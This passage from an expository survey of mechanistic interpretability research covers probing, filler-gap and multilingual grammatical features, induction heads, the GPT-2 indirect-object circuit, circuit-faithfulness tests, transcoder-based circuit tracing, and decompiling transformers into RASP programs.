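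These results show that a strong probe's high score is poor evidence for or against the claim that ELMo uses parts of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is itself unnatural. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, but the control task gives the word the same label in every sentence, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Selectivity therefore measures only one source of misleading probe scores, memorisation, and doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

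### One missing object, seven constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it because its object, "who", comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Many theories treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as sharing this dependency between filler and gap, even though they look different. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether language models also treat these constructions alike.

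They built pairs of sentences in which an early difference determines what can follow the verb. The last item in each cell below is the continuation they tested.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked + full stop | I know that the man liked + him |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked + full stop | I wonder if the man liked + him |
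| Direct question | Who did the man like + question mark | Did the man like + him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked + was | The boy and the man liked + him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked + full stop | It was clear that the man liked + the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked + was | That the man liked + it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked + full stop | Actually, the man liked + the boy |

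Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search, but learned only one direction at each layer and word position. Training adjusts the direction until swapping in the source sentence's value along it makes the model continue the base sentence in the way that fits the source. The important test is whether the direction also works on constructions left out of training. For example, if a direction learned from the other six constructions makes the model put a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked", then clefts share something with those constructions inside the model.

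The main experiments used Pythia-1.4b, with 200 sentences and their partners for training and 400 other sentences for testing. The score measured how much the intervention raised the odds of the source's continuation over the base's. Two controls tested for trivial explanations. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs such as "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs such as "liked", which need an object. It used the same continuations, a full stop and "him", so it would detect a direction that only meant "expect a full stop".

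In the single-clause sentences, the learned directions transferred significantly better to the held-out constructions than to either control, at every position from the filler to the verb. The two larger models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, gave similar results. The second control is really informative only at the verb, because its paired sentences don't differ in any relevant way before that, but the result held there too. These results are good evidence that the model has a variable the theory predicts, and that the variable has the predicted effect on what comes next.

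Other results fit the theory less well. Changing "who" to "what" makes the filler inanimate but, on the usual account, doesn't change the sentence's structure. Yet transfer was weaker when the training and test sentences differed in animacy, even within a single construction. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human speech, where people are more likely to repeat a sentence structure if they also repeat some of its words.

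When Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time, directions from common constructions tended to transfer well to others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from them. They suggest that rare constructions don't occur often enough in training to get a mechanism of their own. There were two exceptions. Relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization, which is rare, benefited little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. That is plausible, but seven constructions are a small sample for supporting both a trend and an explanation of its exceptions.

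The directions also worked less well on longer sentences. The team applied directions from one-clause sentences to two-clause ones, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked". The effect was strong for the first few words, before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause is coming. It dropped at the first verb and gradually recovered by the second.

All these sentences came from English templates. More fundamentally, the method finds a direction that signals whether to expect a gap, but doesn't show how the model recognises "who" as a filler, how it cancels the expectation once the gap has passed, or where it keeps the filler's identity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that models seem to reuse mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, but that these mechanisms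 are distributed, depend on frequency and are only partly understood.

### One plural for many languages?

A model that handles several languages could represent "plural" once, or separately for each language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, using 23 languages and two models with 8 billion weights each. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English text, while Aya-23-8B was designed for all 23 languages.

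The team first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

h ≈ c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each v is a direction called a feature, and most of the numbers f are zero for any given input. Separately, the team trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as gender in French. They then found the 32 features that most influenced each probe and compared the lists across languages.

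For some concepts the lists overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the languages that have it. When the researchers removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

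This shows what the probes rely on, which may differ from what Llama relies on. The autoencoder could also exaggerate the sharing, because it was trained mostly on English text and may lack features specific to other languages, though the researchers did check that it could reconstruct activations from those languages.

In a more direct test, the team forced a single feature, such as the one for past tense, to a multiple of its highest normal value while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other grammatical properties, but for some concepts it often failed. The right strength varied with the concept and the language, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one word endlessly. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translations.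 The experiment shows that a shared feature can control grammar in several languages. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the feature this way, because the forced values were outside the feature's normal range.

The features didn't match linguists' grammatical categories exactly. Pairs of concept values shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. Many languages express the two together, as French does in the pronoun "il".

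### Which rule does training produce?

The studies so far examine models that already know a language. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* instead asks when training leads a network to the hierarchical rule, which follows the structure of the sentence, rather than a linear rule, which follows only the order of the words. One of its five tasks is to turn statements into questions:

- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
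- Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

To form a question, the network has to move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front of the sentence. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, and the hierarchical rule moves the one that belongs to the main verb. Both rules give the same result for every question in the training data, but they give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

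McCoy, Frank and Linzen had found that networks without a built-in tree structure tended to learn the linear rule. They trained these networks only to produce the output sentence from the input. The newer study compared this way of training with four others, including language modelling, in which the network also has to predict each word of the input. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, with five random seeds for each combination. Nearly all scored close to 100% on ordinary test sentences. Only language modelling led to good results in all five tasks on the sentences that separate the rules, though its average for English questions was about 75%, with some seeds reaching 100%. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when it trained as a language model, so the design of the earlier networks can't fully explain why they tended to learn the linear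 rule.

The difference between training methods was not absolute. A 12-layer transformer trained to predict only the output, one word at a time within a single network, reached a perfect score in three of five runs with different random seeds. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites other work in which training models on ordinary text first also encouraged them to learn hierarchical rules, especially when the text began with simple speech addressed to children.

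The researchers took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions. They learned an on-off switch for each of its 48 attention heads without changing the weights. With one set of heads switched on, the network followed the hierarchical rule 100% of the time. With another set, the linear subnetwork, it followed the rule 0% of the time but still got the ordinary sentences right. The researchers could find both subnetworks for most of the later training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. After they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

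The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights, so switching heads off can't create the rules on its own. It could still produce a combination of heads that never acts alone in the full network. The result also doesn't show how either subnetwork identifies the right auxiliary. In transformers with only one head per layer, the full networks generalised correctly about 70% of the time, but the search on average found neither subnetwork, so it is still unknown what those networks were doing.

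The researchers also tried to explain why the hierarchical rule wins. They wrote several grammars for the training sentences of a simpler agreement task and scored each one by

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

A grammar's prior is higher when it has fewer symbols and rules, and its likelihood is higher when it gives the actual sentences more probability. The researchers scored grammars on a varied dataset with 120 sentence types and a simple one with 12. Scores nearer zero are better.

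| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear (verb agrees with the nearest noun) | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all the sentence types | −5141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −2355 | −172 |

On the varied data, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear one 63, so the hierarchical grammar was simpler overall, even though its agreement rule looks more complicated. Transformers trained on this data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. On the simple data, where neither grammar was the simplest, the transformers favoured neither. These results fit the idea that networks favour the simplest adequate grammar, but the evidence comes from few comparisons.

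Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite these results and those of Brinkmann and colleagues as evidence against the view that language models learn only surface statistics. They also accept that the models' internal parses can be wrong and their representations don't always generalise as people's do. Researchers also disagree about whether the rules are real parts of the network.

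### Using theory to limit the hypotheses

A flexible enough mapping can make a wrong algorithm score well. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris therefore propose allowing only mappings that are consistent with known linguistic rules. They would treat each rule as a hypothesis that an intervention could refute.

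Their example uses Turkish forms and comes from phonology, the study of sound patterns in language. In nasal assimilation, an "n" changes to match the consonant after it. The form sen + de comes out as "sende", but sen + ge comes out as "seŋge", where ŋ is the "ng" sound in "sing". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should turn "seŋge" into "senge", and switching it on should turn "sende" into "seŋde", a form that the normal rule never produces. A model that had memorised each form separately would have no single feature that changed them all.

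They also discuss vowel harmony, in which the vowel of an ending matches the vowels before it. They predict that neither intervention will change the pronunciation of "kitapta" ("in the book"), so a researcher would have to check whether an internal variable changes instead. These predictions have no experimental results yet, but they show how a theory can specify an intervention's outcome in advance. In the filler-gap experiments, the theory similarly predicted which constructions should share a mechanism and supplied agreement as a case that should not.

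Such a restriction also limits what researchers can discover. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that tests based on a fixed list of concepts may miss representations the model developed on its own. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives the example of induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict the token that followed it. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, but a search limited to grammatical categories would probably have missed them.

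## How is a description built up from a network's components?

Researchers found induction heads by analysing the components of small transformers, without starting from a grammatical category. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this bottom-up approach reverse engineering. Induction heads are the easiest example because they involve few components and the rule they follow can be written in one line.

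### A one-line rule in the weights

If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head raises the score of "Sally" as the next token. In general,

[… A, B, … A] → B

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. At "Sally", the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "Aunt" to Sally's vector. At the second "Aunt", the query of the head in the later layer, called the induction head, matches the key at "Sally" because of that added information. The induction head then copies "Sally" to the current position. One layer can't do this because Sally's vector initially has no information about "Aunt" for the query to match.

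Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, read the rule directly from a network's weights. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLPs, to look up an item's label in a list of items and labels. They multiplied its weight matrices so that each row and column of the result stood for a token or a position. In the first layer, the large entries linked each position to the one before it. In the second, they linked the current token to positions where the first head had fetched the same token. The output matrix copied whatever the second head retrieved. Apart from some noise left over from training, these patterns describe the network's behaviour on every possible input.

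The team also studied a simplified version of the network. They proved that, under idealised conditions such as weights that start at zero, training can change only 19 independent numbers, however large the network is. In their experiments only three became large. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The other two, β and γ, do the rest:

attention score of a label = β × (query item · item before that label)

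output = γ × (average of the labels, weighted by attention)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The items are random vectors, so this product is large when the two items are the same and usually close to zero otherwise. Most of the attention therefore goes to the right label. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, the mechanism appeared slightly sooner than when they trained all 19.

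Researchers usually identify induction heads in large language models by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial token sequences by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The models evidently need their induction heads for this task, but the heads may do more than apply the one-line rule.

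### Tracing a circuit backwards

When a behaviour involves ordinary language, nobody can read a description of it directly from the network's weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual manual procedure, in which researchers select a behaviour and a dataset, decide what counts as a component, locate the important components by interchange interventions, interpret their roles, and evaluate the result.

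The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the softmax, was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. This measure ignores all other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on the task, presumably because it counts an answer as wrong when a third word scores highest.

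The contrasting inputs had the same grammar but used three names with no repeats, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so no single name was the correct answer.

An ordinary interchange intervention on a head can change everything after it, so it doesn't reveal which later component used the head's output. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which isolates the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

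1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the contrasting one, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its value from the contrasting sentence. Hold every other head at its original value, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

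The researchers started with the model's output as the receiver and worked backwards. Patching any of three heads in the late layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output weights and then through the model's final matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

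The researchers next used the name movers' queries as the receiver, to find what made these heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Patching four heads in the middle layers made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These four, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), get their information from the second "John", where earlier heads have detected the repetition. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

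| Class of head | Number | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after the first "John" | brings "John" forward by one position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | finds the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | finds the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last word | steers the name movers away from "John" |
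| Name mover | 3 | last word | copies the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last word | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last word | mostly idle until the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues summarise what the circuit does as a short algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

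*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as this translation into an algorithm that people can understand. However, the algorithm did not come from the search alone, since Wang and colleagues had chosen the task partly for its simple algorithm. The experiments then showed which components could carry out each step.

The components also revealed something that the algorithm leaves open. A program could discard "John" by remembering the name or by remembering where it first occurred. To find out which of these the S-inhibition heads do, the researchers replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Using unrelated names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the names but reversing "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Over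 six such experiments the results roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. "Name" works in the same way but is 0 when the names are unrelated. The heads therefore transmit both kinds of information, but the position has the greater effect and acts as a pointer to the earlier "John". The induction heads help to produce this pointer, although they usually copy the next token, so a head's role in one task may differ from its role in another.

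### How complete is the circuit?

To isolate the circuit's 26 heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over contrasting sentences built from the same template. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may depend on a head's typical output. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so by this measure it was 87% faithful. But the heads are only part of the mechanism, because all the MLPs kept running and the model couldn't do the task with all of them removed. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, and the team didn't work out what the MLPs do.

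The backup heads show why a high faithfulness score isn't enough. A circuit without them would still score well as long as nobody removed anything. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads, some of which had contributed little before, took over the copying. The researchers suspect that the model learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

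The team therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. This should be small for every K. It was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for damaging combinations one head at a time, they found sets with a score as high as 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

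A simpler circuit with only the 13 most typical heads shows the same problem. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so anyone comparing the two by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. But removing heads at random easily showed that it was less complete than the full circuit.

The last criterion, minimality, requires that removing any one head changes the score, if necessary after removing other heads that could hide its effect. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

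If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. This supports the repetition account, but the three-step algorithm would discard both repeated names and have nothing to output, whereas the model still ranked "Mary" higher in 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens on these sentences.

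Later research found more gaps. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the circuit failed systematically on some types of harmless input. They also cite a 2026 study that traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that these circuits fell into families. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore be an average over several related ones.

### What "verified" can mean

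Researchers may call a circuit verified because it is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when they disable everything else, or because it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when they disable the circuit. These properties can differ, as with the name movers, which normally do most of the copying even though the model performs almost as well without them.

Either test requires choosing how to disable a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Some of the choices change what the test measures, even though they sound like technicalities.

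| Choice | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Part to replace | a component's whole output, or one connection | replacing an output affects every later component that reads it |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, an average, or the value on another input | zero and noise can push the model into states it never normally reaches |
| Positions | all words, or only some | a circuit may include a head at one word but not at another |
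| Direction | disrupt a normal run, or repair a disrupted one | repairing lets information reach the output through connections outside the circuit |

Another problem is that averaging removes only the information that differs between the averaged sentences. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over their original sentences, the averages would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of every sentence, and the circuit would have had less to compute. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the method of ablation (disabling components). They also point out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads, so the remaining heads could still communicate over connections that the description omits.

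Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this freedom can matter. They used ACDC, an automated method that repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest effect on the output, to extract 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models. They tested each circuit first with only the connections that ACDC had selected, and then with all the outgoing connections of every component that sends information within the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. In extreme cases, most of a circuit's apparent success came from connections outside it.

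Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that also checks the interpretation of each component. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads transmit only the identity and position of the repeated name. Then replacing their output with their output on another sentence that has the same repeated name in the same position should preserve the behaviour. The researcher makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In its full form, the test treats every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths, even if we ignore word positions.

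Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
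- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits that people had built into a model and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The greater-than circuit completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit helps complete the documentation of a piece of code.

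| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The discovered circuits' failures are informative because the built-in circuits show that a circuit can pass, but failing doesn't make a discovered circuit worthless. The equivalence test measures how often the model outperforms the circuit, but not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly weaker on every sentence will fail. Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were far from random subnetworks. Their minimality result for indirect objects is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because Shi and colleagues tested individual connections rather than whole heads. In two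 of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect.

Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to find and explain circuits. An agent tested on a published circuit may reproduce it from memory instead of discovering it by examining the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the indirect object circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory. It also made mistakes, such as crediting the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. More generally, the field still has no agreed standard for such tests, and Barez and colleagues propose one in their survey.

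### From heads to features

Heads are convenient units because they are part of the transformer's design, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a head, like a neuron, often does several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore builds circuits from sparse features, like those that Brinkmann and colleagues used to compare languages. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extracted such features from an 18-layer language model and from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

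They used a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the MLPs. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point, a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(Eₖ × residual stream at layer k)

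predicted MLP output at layer n = D₁ₙ × features at layer 1 + … + Dₙₙ × features at layer n

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of the test prompts, although these excluded easy prompts on which the original was very confident. To study a single prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but the corrections guarantee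 this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match also holds only for that one input, since another input would produce different errors.

The local replacement model makes it possible to calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

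The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold. Drawing them as arrows gives an attribution graph, which begins at the tokens of the prompt and ends at the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers remove the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

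In one example, the model correctly completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Other features activate inside an acronym. This mechanism resembles a program that takes the first letter of each word and joins the letters, but the graph describes only this one prompt.

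People write the verbal labels after looking at texts that strongly activate a feature, the tokens it promotes, and sometimes its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human ones more reliable. They also merged features by hand. For example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three as one.

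Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. There too, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph.

### Checking labels and graphs

A feature's label can fit every example a person has looked at and still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled many features as promoting a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word might come next, so "promotes 'during'" was too broad a label. In arithmetic, they could test a feature on every two-digit sum, and they found that one they had thought represented the last digit of the answer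 instead detected certain pairs of final digits. Researchers can't test most features in ordinary language this exhaustively.

To test the graphs, the researchers changed features inside the original model. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time. This suppressed the features for that word's initial, and the features that promote "DA" responded to changes in both "Digital" and "Analytics", as the graph predicted.

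Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. If the graph has an arrow from A to B, then changing A is almost certain to change B, because the experiment holds attention fixed and uses the same weights that produced the arrow. We learn more from whether the change continues from B to C and on to the output. The researchers also changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little.

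Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The team also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew in later layers, so a short chain of features is more trustworthy than a long one.

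Each graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They influence later features, but nothing in the graph explains them. When a request for malware was written with deliberately scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A more basic limitation is that the method holds attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. The attribution graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. The researchers acknowledge that older methods could explain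 this case and consider attention one of the most important problems for future work.

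## Can a trained transformer be translated into a readable program?

To explain fully how a network continues "Aunt" with "Sally", a description has to include why a head attends to "Sally" as well as what it copies from there. A program can include both, provided its language suits transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for this purpose, called RASP. It has three main kinds of operation:

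- An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position separately, as an MLP does.
- Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much like a head's attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages a value over the marked positions, much like a head mixing the values it attends to.

The following program, adapted from one of theirs, computes what share of the text so far consists of the letter "x":

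is_x = 1 if tokens = "x", otherwise 0

so_far = select(indices, indices, ≤)

share = aggregate(so_far, is_x)

RASP supplies "tokens" (the symbols) and "indices" (their positions). The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. On the input "xacx" the program gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
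| Positions marked | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others. One can therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. For example, a program that checks two kinds of brackets independently needs two layers and three heads.

### From programs to weights

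Translating a program into a network turned out to be easier than the reverse. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It determines which values each variable can take, builds a small MLP or attention head for each operation, and arranges these parts in layers. The network compiled from the program for the share of "x" has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. Because the correct description of such a network is known in advance, researchers can use it to test interpretability methods.

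*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempted to recover programs from transformers, but used networks that Tracr had compiled. Those networks keep every variable in its own part of the residual stream, which nothing in ordinary training encourages. Weiss and colleagues had trained a two-layer transformer that followed one of their programs and reached 99.9% accuracy, but they had also trained its attention patterns to match the program's. Neither result shows whether a transformer that learns a task through ordinary training implements a short program.

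Indirect evidence suggested that some trained transformers learn short programs. Transformers trained on short inputs also get longer ones right on some tasks but not others, an ability called length generalisation. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) links success to the existence of a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The restriction matters because ordinary RASP allows arithmetic on positions that may require different weights for each input length. A network that had learned a short program valid at every length would handle longer inputs. Confirming this explanation required finding the programs in trained networks.

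### Rewriting the network exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting programs from normally trained transformers. The programs are written in D-RASP, the paper's own dialect of RASP. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax, as a real attention head does. Another operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the next token.

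The obstacle to an exact translation is layer norm, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each attention and MLP layer. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, so the divisor changes with the input. The method assumes that replacing this divisor with a fixed number has almost no effect on the output. If the replacement has no effect, the translation matches the network's output on every input.

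To see how it works, take the first attention layer. The vector at each position is E × token + P × position, where "token" and "position" are lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and E and P are learned matrices. With Q and K as the head's query and key matrices, the score between positions i and j is

(E tokenᵢ + P positionᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tokenⱼ + P positionⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one select line. The term that compares tokens with tokens uses the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, however many dimensions the network's vectors have. Each entry is the score for an ordered pair of tokens. Muşat and colleagues made their small network readable by multiplying its weight matrices in a similar way.

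In deeper layers the translation treats every path through the network as a separate variable, so the program grows rapidly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new copy of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP then doubles it if its work is divided among its inputs. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. In the fourth layer, each head needs a select line for every pair of the 2,000 variables, plus 2,000 aggregate lines, so the four heads need 4 × (2,000² + 2,000) = 16,008,000 lines. The whole four-layer program is exact, but at 16,201,616 lines it is too long for anyone to read.

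### Cutting the program down

The team shortens the program by causal intervention, without ever writing out the full version. They put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through the connection with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training then adjusts the gates to minimise

difference between the outputs of the pruned and original networks + λ × number of open gates

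A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. The method first prunes connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally pairs of query and key variables. While pruning, it also fits the constants that replace the layer-norm divisors.

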